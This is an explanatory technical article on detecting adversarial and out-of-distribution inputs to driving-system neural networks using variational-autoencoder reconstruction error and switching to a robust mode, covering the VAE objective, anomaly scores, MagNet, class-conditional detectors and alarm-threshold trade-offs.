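# Detecting adversarial inputs by variational-autoencoder reconstruction error and switching to a robust mode

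## Adversarial inputs, autoencoders and the idea of a second operating mode

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses an input into a short description and then reconstructs the input from it. A VAE trained only on ordinary data usually reconstructs ordinary inputs well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error can be a sign that someone has tampered with the input. Researchers have proposed using this sign to switch a vehicle or robot from its normal mode to a more cautious or more attack-resistant one.

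*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) tests adversarial inputs on a simulated emergency-braking system. A neural network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image, and a controller sets the brakes from that estimate and the vehicle's own speed. In an undisturbed run, the car starts 98 m behind a stationary vehicle at about 97 km/h and stops 1.83 m short of it. In another run, the researchers make small changes to the camera images from 1.2 seconds onward to push the estimate towards 100 m, whatever the real distance is. The error grows to almost 20 m, and the car brakes too late and hits the vehicle in front. The researchers altered the image data directly, and they concede that an attacker might not be able to produce these changes in the physical world.

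### Attacked, unfamiliar or broken

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a learned model give a wrong output. The alteration can be small because the attacker tailors it to the model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared random noise with optimised attacks on openpilot, a driver-assistance system sold to the public. When the car ahead was within 20 m, random noise on its part of the image shifted the distance estimate by 0.30 m on average, while the strongest optimised attack shifted it by 34.45 m.

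An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data, whether or not anybody tampered with it. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kangaroo in front of a car whose training images came from cities. A familiar vehicle with an unusual trailer or a familiar street in unfamiliar weather also counts. Sensor faults, such as dead or shifted pixels, also produce data unlike the training set, but the cause is the hardware, and the scene may be ordinary.

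These categories overlap, and a reconstruction detector does not separate them. It measures how badly the copy matches the input, and a sticker, a snowstorm and a failing camera can all produce a large error. Cai and colleagues accordingly describe their method as detecting "adversarial, and more generally, out-of-distribution examples". The distinction matters because the right response depends on the cause. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a backup sensor can help when a camera breaks, but not when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar form. A designer who connects a reconstruction alarm to one fixed response is assuming that the response will work tolerably well in all of these cases.

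### From the camera to the brakes

Automated driving systems turn sensor data into motion through a chain of components. Perception locates the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. Trajectory prediction forecasts where nearby road users will move, using their recent positions and sometimes a map. The planner chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, and the controller converts these into steering, throttle and braking.

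Simpler products use a shorter chain. In adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, a network estimates that car's distance and relative speed. A planner generates several candidate speed profiles, the system picks the one with the lowest speed and risk, and a controller calculates the throttle or brake (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*). A wrong distance estimate therefore leads to a wrong speed unless another sensor, such as radar, contradicts the camera.

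Attackers can interfere with a driving system at several points. With access to the vehicle's software or internal network, they can alter the digital image between the camera and the perception model. Without such access, they can alter physical objects. Zhou and colleagues compare earlier attacks that used stickers on road signs, patches on the road surface and a large patch on the back of a truck, which they expect human drivers to notice easily. Other attacks in their comparison change the system's internal state variables or its final control commands rather than the image.

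An attacker can also use the motion of another vehicle. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) modified the path of a car near the automated vehicle, keeping it within 1 m of the original path and its speeds and accelerations in the range of real traffic. Across three prediction models and three datasets, the average forecast error rose by 167%, and 62% of the attacks moved the forecast by more than half a lane width. In one case, the attacker's car drove straight on beside the automated vehicle, but the model predicted that it would cut in. The planning software commanded braking at 12 m/s², which exceeded its limit for normal driving and risks a rear-end collision on a busy road. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) also used realistic paths to raise prediction error by more than 50%, and in simulation their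 attacks caused the automated vehicle to leave the road or hit other cars.

Where a detector has to be placed depends on where the attack enters the system. A VAE that receives camera frames can in principle react to an altered image or a patch on a truck, since both change the pixels it has to reconstruct. It cannot detect a falsified speed reading further down the chain. A car on a crafted path looks like any other car in each frame, so a detector for that attack has to work on the sequence of positions.

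### Copying as a test

An autoencoder consists of two networks that engineers train together. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a latent code, a list of numbers much shorter than the input. The decoder turns the code back into a copy $\hat{x}$. Training reduces the difference between the two, commonly the squared reconstruction error

$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 .$$

The code is too short to store every pixel, so the network has to exploit regularities in its training data, such as roads receding towards a horizon and cars having wheels and rear lights. A VAE's encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes rather than a single code. The decoder rebuilds the input from a code sampled from that distribution, and training also keeps the distributions close to a simple standard distribution.

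A decoder trained on data without attacks learns to produce only normal-looking outputs, and it tends to produce one even when the input is abnormal. A clean input therefore comes back nearly unchanged, while an adversarial input comes back as something closer to clean data. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attributes the high reconstruction loss to this difference between the adversarial input and its reconstruction. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) gives a geometric version of the same idea, in which inputs that arise in the same way as the training data have codes on the same surface as the training codes, and so reconstruct with little error. The defender sets the alarm threshold using errors measured on a validation set of normal data held back from training.

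Detection by reconstruction error is attractive for security because the defender doesn't need to know the attack in advance. A classifier that learns from examples of known attacks may fail on a new one. *MagNet* (2017), a defence for image classifiers by Meng and Chen that uses ordinary autoencoders, needs neither adversarial examples nor knowledge of how attackers make them, and Meng and Chen argue that it generalises better for that reason. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the defence catches every attack. *MagNet* did well against several attacks made with knowledge of the classifier but not of the detector, a setting that *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) calls oblivious. That paper reports that, in the same setting, *MagNet* did less well against an attack that measures the size of its changes by the sum of their absolute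 values (the L1 norm) instead of the square root of their summed squares (the L2 norm).

A strange input also does not always produce a wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks may learn different features from the same data. The autoencoder can fail to reconstruct an odd advertising hoarding that the distance network ignores, or accurately reconstruct a pattern that causes a large error in the distance network. Reconstruction error describes how the autoencoder handles the input. Engineers who use it to judge the protected model are assuming that the two are related, and they have to test that assumption for each pair of networks.

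### Why keep two modes

Engineers who know how to make a model resist attacks could use the resistant model all the time. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs paired with correct answers, and the gains can be large. When Chen and colleagues retrained openpilot's model on a mixture of attacks, the average error within 20 m under the strongest attack fell from 34.45 m to 5.84 m. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that, with a hardened predictor feeding the planner, serious accidents under attack fell by 100% compared with a model trained only on clean data.

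The objection to adversarial training is that it may worsen performance on clean inputs. Chen and colleagues warn of this, and they report an error of −43.04 m at long range for their retrained model. That figure is somewhat suspect, because it comes from images with random noise, not clean ones, and the same model's long-range errors under the three optimised attacks were all below 1.5 m. It looks more like one anomalous result than a general failure at long range.

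In their tests, a defence that randomly resized and padded each image and added noise cut the distance error under the strongest attack from 34.45 m to 5.04 m at close range. On images with only random noise, however, it changed the error for cars 60 to 80 m away from 0.14 m to −24.18 m. An estimate 24 m too short makes a car brake for traffic that is still far off, which is a good reason not to run the defence all the time.

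A system can therefore have two modes. Engineers choose the normal mode for its performance on clean inputs, and it runs while no alarm is active. The robust mode takes over after an alarm and limits the harm from an attack, but it performs worse than the normal mode if there was no attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, but used a simple rule instead of a VAE as the detector. The rule flagged a path if its acceleration varied too much. As the robust measure, they smoothed the observed path before prediction.

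| Measure | Prediction error under attack | Prediction error in normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth every path | −13% | +28% |
| Smooth flagged paths only | −12% | +6% |
| Retrain the model with smoothed and randomly perturbed paths, no detector | −26% | +11% |

Switching kept nearly all of the benefit of smoothing and removed most of the harm it does in normal cases, even though the detector was mediocre. The detector caught 88% of adversarial paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. The retrained model, which has one mode and no detector, reduced the error under attack by about twice as much, but also did about twice as much harm in normal cases. On these figures, a second mode is a reasonable option but not clearly the best one.

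A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the share of inputs under attack, $B$ the error that robust mode removes from an attacked input, and $C$ the error that it adds to a clean one. The detector catches a share $d$ of attacks and raises an alarm on a share $f$ of clean inputs. On average, switching beats staying in robust mode permanently when

$$(1-p)(1-f)\,C > p(1-d)\,B ,$$

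and it beats having no robust mode at all when

$$p\,d\,B > (1-p)\,f\,C .$$

When attacks are rare, the first condition is easy to meet and the second is hard. If 1% of inputs were attacked and the detector had the 88% and 27% rates above, robust mode would have to help about 30 times as much on an attacked input as it harms on a clean one. That may well hold where an attack means a crash and a false alarm means a slightly worse forecast, but it probably doesn't where an alarm triggers hard braking on a motorway.

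### The loop in five steps

Put together, the scheme runs as follows, many times a second.

1. **Input.** The system receives a camera frame, or the last few seconds of another vehicle's positions.
2. **Score.** The VAE rebuilds the input, and the mismatch gives an anomaly score.
3. **Alarm.** A rule compares the score, or a run of recent scores, with a threshold.
4. **Mode.** An alarm moves the system from normal to robust mode, for instance to a hardened predictor, a repaired image or a backup sensor.
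5. **Plan.** The planner works from the robust mode's outputs and may also slow down or leave more room.

The plan moves the vehicle, which changes the next input. A recorded dataset lacks this feedback, so it can show whether steps 2 and 3 work but not whether the car avoids the crash. That requires a closed-loop test, which includes the feedback. Dean Pomerleau used reconstruction to choose between driving networks as early as 1992, but Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of such monitors stop at step 3, raising a flag.

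A false alarm is an alarm on an input that nobody attacked. An alarm triggered by a snowstorm is therefore false, even if the extra caution is welcome. A missed attack is an attacked input that raises no alarm. The detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm. A car at 97 km/h covers about 13 m in half a second, so a correct alarm can still come too late to be useful.

All of these measures depend on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about both the model and the detector, and so looks for an input that misleads the model but still reconstructs well. A detection rate measured against oblivious attackers, who don't know about the detector, is weak evidence of how well it will detect adaptive attacks.

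## How a variational autoencoder scores an input

Kingma and Welling (2013) designed the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* to model how data arise, not to detect attacks. The anomaly score is a by-product of training, and the training objective explains much of what a reconstruction score detects and misses.

### The training objective

A VAE assumes that every input arises in two steps. Chance first picks a latent code $z$ from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution in each coordinate. The input $x$ then comes from a distribution $p(x \mid z)$, which the decoder computes from the code. A good model makes the training data probable, so training should raise

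$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz .$$

When the decoder is a neural network, this integral has no workable solution. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a lower bound on its logarithm, which a computer can estimate cheaply:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the distribution over codes that the encoder outputs for $x$. The first term is the expected log-likelihood of the input given the code. It is high when the decoder reconstructs $x$ closely from codes drawn from $q(z \mid x)$.

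The second term subtracts the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero when they are identical. If the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate of the code, the term is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL penalty, but it carries no information because its distribution is the same for every input. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 encodes a specific value and adds about 3.8 to the penalty. Training therefore favours using a coordinate only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty.

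The gap between $\log p(x)$ and the bound is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the correct distribution for that input. Training narrows this gap only on the training data, so a low bound on a strange input can mean that the input is improbable or that the encoder has output a poor code for it. Either may justify an alarm, but the bound is not a reliable measure of how rare the input is.

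The squared error comes from a particular choice of decoder. Suppose the decoder outputs a copy $\hat{x}$ and treats the $D$ coordinates of the input as normally distributed around it with a fixed variance $\tau^2$. Then

$$\log p(x \mid z) = -\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\tau^2).$$

The last part is constant, so raising the likelihood is the same as lowering the squared error. Multiplying the whole objective by $-2\tau^2$ shows that training minimises, on average over sampled codes,

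$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + 2\tau^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

The variance $\tau^2$ thus sets how heavily the loss penalizes information in the code relative to reconstruction error. Many designers instead fix the variance at 1 and multiply the KL term by a weight $\beta$, which has the same effect. They call the result a β-VAE.

For black-and-white data, the usual decoder outputs a probability for each pixel, and the first term becomes a cross-entropy instead of a squared error. The score can differ from the training loss. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, train on cross-entropy but score by squared error.

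### From input to score

After training, the detector encodes the input, decodes the resulting code and compares the reconstruction with the original. A VAE's encoder outputs means $\mu(x)$ and standard deviations $\sigma(x)$ rather than a single code, so the detector can decode either the mean, $z = \mu(x)$, or a sample, $z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication.

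Decoding the mean of the encoder's distribution gives the same score every time, whereas decoding a random sample makes the score vary slightly between runs but also includes the encoder's uncertainty. With a linear decoder whose columns are $w_j$, the average squared error over samples equals the error of the mean's reconstruction plus $\sum_j \sigma_j^2 \lVert w_j \rVert^2$, where $\sigma_j$ is the encoder's standard deviation in latent dimension $j$. An input whose code has high variance therefore scores higher even if the mean's reconstruction is good.

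Sampling also takes time. Cai and colleagues' emergency-braking system processes a frame every 50 ms, and its detector draws several copies of each frame and scores them all. Five copies took about 19 ms, ten took 38 ms and twenty took 77 ms. With twenty copies the detector would fall behind the camera, although they describe these times as much smaller than the frame interval.

### A plane in three dimensions

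Suppose clean data points have three coordinates and the third is always zero, so they all lie on a plane. An autoencoder with a two-number code can store the first two coordinates and output zero for the third, which reconstructs every clean point exactly.

An attacker takes the clean point $(1, 1, 0)$ and adds a perturbation of 0.1 in the plane and 0.02 off it:

$$x = (1.1,\; 1,\; 0.02), \qquad \hat{x} = (1.1,\; 1,\; 0), \qquad x - \hat{x} = (0,\; 0,\; 0.02).$$

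The squared error is 0.0004, so the score captures less than 4% of the perturbation's squared length of 0.0104. The copy keeps the in-plane part of the perturbation because $(1.1, 1, 0)$ is an ordinary clean point. More generally, if $P$ is the projection onto the plane and $\delta$ is the perturbation, then $s(x + \delta) = \lVert (I - P)\,\delta \rVert^2$ for any clean $x$.

This detector can be useful because an attacker has a reason to leave the plane. Suppose the protected model estimates a distance in metres as $f(x) = 10x_1 + 200x_3$. Its training data always had $x_3 = 0$, so training put no limit on the factor of 200. The perturbation shifts the estimate by 5 m, and 4 m of that comes from the small off-plane part. An attacker who considers only $f$ will push in the steep direction, which the autoencoder removes. An attacker who also knows about the autoencoder can stay in the plane,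 but must then change $x_1$ by 0.5 to get the same 5 m shift.

A linear VAE behaves almost like this. Kingma and Welling cite an earlier result that, as the decoder's variance shrinks to zero, the linear version of such a model becomes principal component analysis, which projects data onto their directions of greatest variance. When the decoder's variance is larger, the KL term pulls codes towards zero and the copies shrink a little. If the clean data have variance 1 in each direction of the plane and the decoder's variance is 0.01, the best linear VAE copies 99% of each coordinate. A clean point two units from the centre then has an error of 0.02, as large as the trace that the attack left, so even in the simplest case a harmless but uncommon input can look like an attack.

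### Where a nonlinear VAE differs

Camera images do not lie on a plane, and a deep VAE does not project onto one. Write $r(x) = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of an input that the copy misses, and $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the copy with respect to the input. For a small perturbation,

$$r(x + \delta) \approx r(x) + (I - J)\,\delta .$$

In the ideal linear case, $r(x)$ is zero for clean data and $J$ is the projection $P$. A VAE trained on images satisfies neither condition. It usually loses fine texture and sharp edges, so even clean images have some error. Squaring the expression then produces a cross term, $2\,r(x)^{\top}(I - J)\,\delta$, which can be negative, so a small perturbation can lower an image's score.

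The derivatives in $J$ can also be large, so a slight change in the input moves the code a long way. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-Off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, found such jumps in VAEs trained on brain scans. The codes of abnormal scans were at least ten times as far from healthy codes as one set of healthy codes was from another, and the decoder did not compensate for the difference. Its copy then differs from the input even in places that were normal. The larger error may make an anomaly easier to detect, but it also makes the copy less useful as a repaired input or for finding which part of the image has changed.

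Conversely, Senellart and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders with the lowest error on normal data generalised so well that they sometimes reproduced the anomalies too. The same can happen in the linear example if the code has three numbers instead of two. The network can then copy any point in the space, and the whole error, including the 0.02, can disappear.

### The scores in use

Squared error is one of several ways to compare an input with its copy. The table gives five scores for the attacked point from the plane example, assuming a decoder standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate and the ideal copy described above.

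| Score | Formula | Attacked point in the plane example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ | 0.0004 |
| Largest error in any coordinate | $\max_i \lvert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rvert$ | 0.02 |
| Reconstruction probability (low values are suspicious) | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x \mid z^{(l)})$ | 7.4 times lower than for the clean point |
| Shift of the latent code | $\lVert \mu(x) - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert$ | 0.1, if the reference is the clean point's code |
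| Change in the protected model's output | $\lvert f(x) - f(\hat{x}) \rvert$ | 4 m |

**Squared error** sums the squared differences between an input and its reconstruction. *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack* (2020) reports that this error rises considerably as an attack grows stronger. The paper's detector needs attacked examples for training because it passes the error to a small classifier that learns to separate attacked inputs from clean ones.

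The **largest error** is suited to detecting attacks that change a few pixels a lot. In an image of 10,000 pixels, an attack that leaves an error of 0.5 on 100 pixels adds 25 to the squared error, and so does one that leaves an error of 0.05 on every pixel. The largest error is 0.5 for the first attack and 0.05 for the second, while the sum of absolute errors is 50 for the first and 500 for the second. *MagNet* makes the same point about norms in general, and uses the L1 and L2 norms, which it describes as sufficient in practice. The drawback of the largest error is that a single sharp edge or dead pixel can determine it.

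**Reconstruction probability** comes from An and Cho's (2015) *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*. Their decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate. The detector draws $L$ codes, decodes each into a distribution, and averages the probability of the original input under these distributions. Because the squared error is divided by the variance, a given error lowers the score more where normal data vary less. For a pixel in moving foliage with a standard deviation of 0.2, an error of 0.1 lowers the log-probability by 0.125. For a pixel of smooth road with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same error lowers it by 12.5.

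An and Cho tested the score on handwritten digits, with one digit left out of training as the anomaly, and on records of network intrusions. They report that it detected these anomalies better than ordinary autoencoders and principal component analysis did, but they did not test it on adversarial inputs.

For continuous data such as pixel values or positions, the formula gives a probability density, which depends on the units and the number of coordinates and can exceed 1. The threshold therefore still needs calibrating, although An and Cho also claim that the score makes thresholds more objective because a probability of 1% means the same for any data. A smaller problem is that their algorithm averages probabilities, while they describe the score as an estimate of the first term of the training objective, which averages log-probabilities. The two versions can rank inputs differently, because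 one good sample can make the average probability high even when one bad sample makes the average log-probability low.

The **shift of the latent code** responds to the part of a perturbation that the other scores miss. In the plane example it is 0.1, five times the error that remains in the copy. The detector never receives the clean version of an attacked input, so it has to compare the code with the prior, the average code of normal data or the code of the previous frame. If it uses the prior, a move from 1.0 to 1.1 in one coordinate raises the KL term by about 0.1, which ordinary variation between clean inputs would hide. Pham (2025), in *Contributions to Label-Efficient Learning in Computer Vision and Remote Sensing*, lists the KL term among the usual VAE scores, together with the derivative of the whole objective with respect to the input. Pham's own detectors combine a measure of deviation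 in the code with a reconstruction score, which is sensible because the two respond to different parts of a change.

The **change in the protected model's output** measures a difference in the quantity the system uses. If the distance network outputs 80 m for a frame and 15 m for the copy of that frame, something is wrong even if the two images look alike. In the plane example, this score detects 4 m of a 5 m error. It misses the remaining 1 m because the copy also contains the in-plane perturbation.

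For a classifier, the output is a list of class probabilities, and MagNet compares the two lists $P = f(x)$ and $Q = f(\hat{x})$ by their Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \Vert Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \Vert M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

When a classifier is very confident, its probabilities for the input and the copy can be nearly identical even if its raw scores differ a lot. For example, if the raw scores for two classes are 20 and 0 on the input and 10 and 0 on the copy, the first class gets a probability above 0.9999 in both cases. MagNet therefore divides the raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 10, the first class's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73.

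Alibi Detect's *Variational Auto-Encoder Adversarial Detector*, the documentation of a ready-made software tool, describes using this score for training as well. By default, the tool gives a weight of 1 to the divergence between the classifier's outputs on the input and the copy, and a weight of 0 to the usual VAE objective. Training therefore doesn't directly push the network to make the copy look like the input, only to make the classifier's outputs on the two similar. The result may be a good detector, but it is barely a VAE in Kingma and Welling's sense, and a planner or operator could not rely on its copies as images.

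### Giving the decoder the prediction

All the scores so far leave the protected model's prediction out of the copy. An attack on that model usually changes the input very little and the prediction a great deal, so leaving the prediction out wastes the strongest clue. A detector can instead condition the copy on the prediction:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}(x, f(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

Kalaria and colleagues give the example of a cat picture that an attacker has altered so that a classifier labels it a dog. Their detector has a separate encoder and decoder for each class, trained on clean, correctly labeled images. The label "dog" selects the pair trained only on dogs, which produces a dog-like reconstruction. Because the input still looks like a cat, the reconstruction error is large. If the label is correct, the reconstruction matches the input better and the error is small.

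Using the predicted label also makes the detector less likely to mistake random noise for an attack. Noise rarely changes the label, so a noisy image of a cat still goes to the cat networks and should reconstruct well. However, the score mainly measures whether the image and the prediction agree. It can therefore flag an ordinary image that the classifier mislabels, which is probably useful, but it can also miss a strange input that happens to get the right label.

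Separate networks are not an option when the prediction is a continuous distance. Cai and colleagues build the distance estimate into the VAE itself. They train the network on three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c \mid x) \Vert p(c)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(c \mid x)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \Vert p(z \mid c)\big)\big].$$

The first term keeps the predicted distance $c$ close to the true distance during training, and the second rewards accurate reconstructions, as before. The third replaces the single prior $p(z)$ with a separate prior $p(z \mid c)$ for each distance, so the codes of near and far scenes occupy different regions. When an attack pushes the estimate for a nearby car towards 100 m, the code moves into the region for distant cars, and the decoder produces an image of a road with a car far away.

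The attack changes each pixel by 0.02. If the copy contained none of that change, it would add about 0.0004 per pixel to the squared error of a good copy. Where the attack makes the copy show grey road in place of a dark car, a pixel may be wrong by 0.3, which adds 0.09, more than 200 times as much. By this rough estimate, the detector responds more to the copying errors that the attack causes than to the perturbation itself.

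The design by Kalaria and colleagues passes the wrong label directly to the decoder. In the design by Cai and colleagues, the estimate and the code come from shared layers and are trained to agree, but this does not guarantee that they will agree on an attacked input. Plots of the codes show that the two did move together under the attack tested. Cai and colleagues did not measure how much the prediction contributed to their detector's performance and leave that comparison to future work.

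Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) compared two reconstruction-based detectors in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, although their networks were not VAEs. They attached a decoder to each of two convolutional classifiers with the same number of parameters. One decoder received the whole last hidden layer, and the other received only the units assigned to the predicted class. Each detector's threshold let through 95% of clean handwritten digits. The hardest attack was Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

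| Carlini-Wagner attack on handwritten digits | Successful and undetected, whole layer | Successful and undetected, predicted class only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses the wrong digit | 47% | 8% |
| Any wrong digit will do | 63% | 28% |

This is decent evidence that conditioning helps, but it comes from a very simple dataset. The benefit also appears only under the strongest attack, because both detectors caught every adversarial input from the three easier ones. Qin and colleagues found their highest miss rates on colour photographs of house numbers, where pixel-by-pixel distance is a worse guide to how similar two images look. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (2020) applies the same method to patches.

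Conditioning can expose a wrong prediction only if that prediction implies a visibly different scene. This matters for driving because a car's width in the image is roughly inversely proportional to its distance, so it halves between 10 m and 20 m but shrinks by only a ninth between 80 m and 90 m. The same 10 m error would therefore be much harder to detect far away than close up, though it is also usually less dangerous there.

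### MagNet, the design of 2017

MagNet came before most of these refinements, and its autoencoders used neither a prior nor sampling. A set of detectors examined each input, and the system rejected the input if any detector flagged it. Otherwise, another autoencoder, the "reformer", reconstructed the input, and the classifier labelled the reconstruction.

The detectors and the reformer complement each other. A strong attack moves the input far from normal data, where reconstruction is poor and the detectors can flag it. A weak attack may go undetected, but it leaves the input close enough to normal data that reconstructing it often restores the right label. In the plane example, the reformer would cut the distance error from 5 m to 1 m. The defence is weakest against attacks of intermediate strength, which can be too strong for repair and too weak for detection. Meng and Chen saw this dip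 in their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, although accuracy stayed above 80% at every strength they tried for that attack.

For handwritten digits, they used one detector based on L1 error and another based on L2 error. For CIFAR-10, they combined an L1 detector with two that compared the classifier's outputs, one at a temperature of 10 and the other at 40. The CIFAR-10 autoencoders did not shrink the image. Their hidden layers held three values per pixel, as many as the colour image itself, so the explanation that the code is too short to hold an attack does not really apply to them. Training on noisy images with the clean ones as targets kept them from simply copying their input.

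In 2017, Meng and Chen tested a defence that they counted as successful on an attacked image if the detectors rejected the image or the classifier labelled its reconstructed copy correctly. They reported success rates above 99% on nine of ten attacks on digits and 92.0% on the tenth. On CIFAR-10, the rates ranged from 76.3% to 100%. Some of the digit attacks were weak, since the unprotected classifier still labelled 96.8% and 91.1% of the images correctly under the two simplest. But the three versions of Carlini's attack reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy to 0% on both datasets.

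On clean digits, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%, which means 40% more errors. Meng and Chen call this reduction small, but it would be hard to accept in a system that runs all the time.

These figures all assume an attacker who doesn't know the defence's parameters. Meng and Chen conceded that an attacker who had the reformer's parameters could defeat it every time. They responded by training eight reformers and picking one at random, which brought accuracy back to about 81% in a test without the detectors. That is roughly what one would expect if an attack built for one reformer always beats that one and fails against each of the other seven about 92% of the time. The defence therefore works only if attacks built for one reformer usually fail against the others. Meng and Chen also acknowledged that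 their good results might only reflect the weakness of the attacks available in 2017.

### Better copies, worse detection

A designer still has to choose the length of the code and the weight $\beta$ on the KL term. Senellart and colleagues found that training several VAEs and keeping the one that best reconstructs held-out normal data can pick the worst detector. This is the obvious method because it needs no examples of attacks.

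Researchers trained β-VAEs on 545 brain scans from 302 healthy people. The scans show how much sugar each part of the brain takes up. The researchers created anomalies by lowering the uptake in healthy scans in the pattern typical of Alzheimer's disease, so every abnormal scan had a known healthy version. They measured how well the reconstruction error at each point of the scan located the altered region. Across twelve combinations of code length (20, 64 or 256) and $\beta$ (0.1 to 100), the least constrained models reconstructed healthy scans best but were worst at locating the changes.

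The table gives some of their results for a code length of 64. Average precision measures how well the errors single out the altered region, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Model | Mean squared error on healthy scans (× 10⁻³) | Average precision, milder change | Average precision, stronger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.14 | 48 ± 3 | 79 ± 2 |
| β = 10 | 1.18 | 51 ± 5 | 81 ± 3 |
| β = 50 | 1.26 | 56 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
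| β rising to 50 in cycles | 1.22 | 56 ± 2 | 83 ± 2 |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 56 ± 1 | 85 ± 1 |

The last two rows are the proposed remedies. In the cyclical schedule, $\beta$ starts at zero while the network learns to make good copies, then rises to regularize the codes. Training repeats this cycle three times. The Sparse VAE makes the noise in each code coordinate proportional to the size of its mean, $\sigma_j^2 = \alpha_j \mu_j^2$, and learns the factors $\alpha_j$. The KL term pushes these factors up, so a coordinate that contributes little to the copy becomes noisy and the decoder relies on it less. The extra noise also trains the decoder to return a healthy scan from codes somewhat outside the healthy range. The Sparse VAE gets most of the gain in detection with only a small loss in copy quality.

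Senellart and colleagues trained one model from 30 random starting points and found large differences in how healthy its reconstructions of abnormal scans looked. The best runs placed the latent codes of abnormal scans closest to those of normal scans. This is a problem for combining reconstruction error with a latent-shift score, which works best when abnormal codes lie far from normal ones.

There are good reasons to test this finding before applying it to attack detection. The gains are modest compared with the variation between runs, and they are in locating a simulated change. When Senellart and colleagues used one score per scan to tell 50 real patients from 50 healthy people, every model ranked a patient above a healthy person about 81% of the time, and none was significantly better than the others. Raising an alarm on a camera frame is more like this second task, because it requires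 a decision about the whole input.

Low error on clean data is not a sufficient reason to choose a detector. It is safer to set $\beta$ and the code length using held-out attacked inputs, although this gives up some of the independence from known attacks that made reconstruction attractive.

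## Turning the score into an alarm, and the cost of false alarms

The designer sets the alarm threshold by scoring every frame in held-out clean recordings and picking a value that only a small share of the scores exceed. With 10,000 frames and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th-largest score. Using training frames would make the threshold too low, because the autoencoder has learned to copy them and their errors are lower than those of new clean frames.

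The procedure becomes unreliable when the target false-alarm rate is very low. At 1%, about 100 of the 10,000 frames lie above the threshold, enough to place it fairly accurately. At one in 10,000, its position depends on a single frame. A car that records ten frames a second collects a million in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they hold much less information than a million independent frames would.

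### What a large area can hide

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of attacked inputs the detector catches against the share of clean inputs it flags. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

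An area of 0.95 sounds good. Suppose that clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to give that area. At ten frames a second, the designer then has these options:

| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Attacked frames caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 75% |
| 1% | 360 | 50% |
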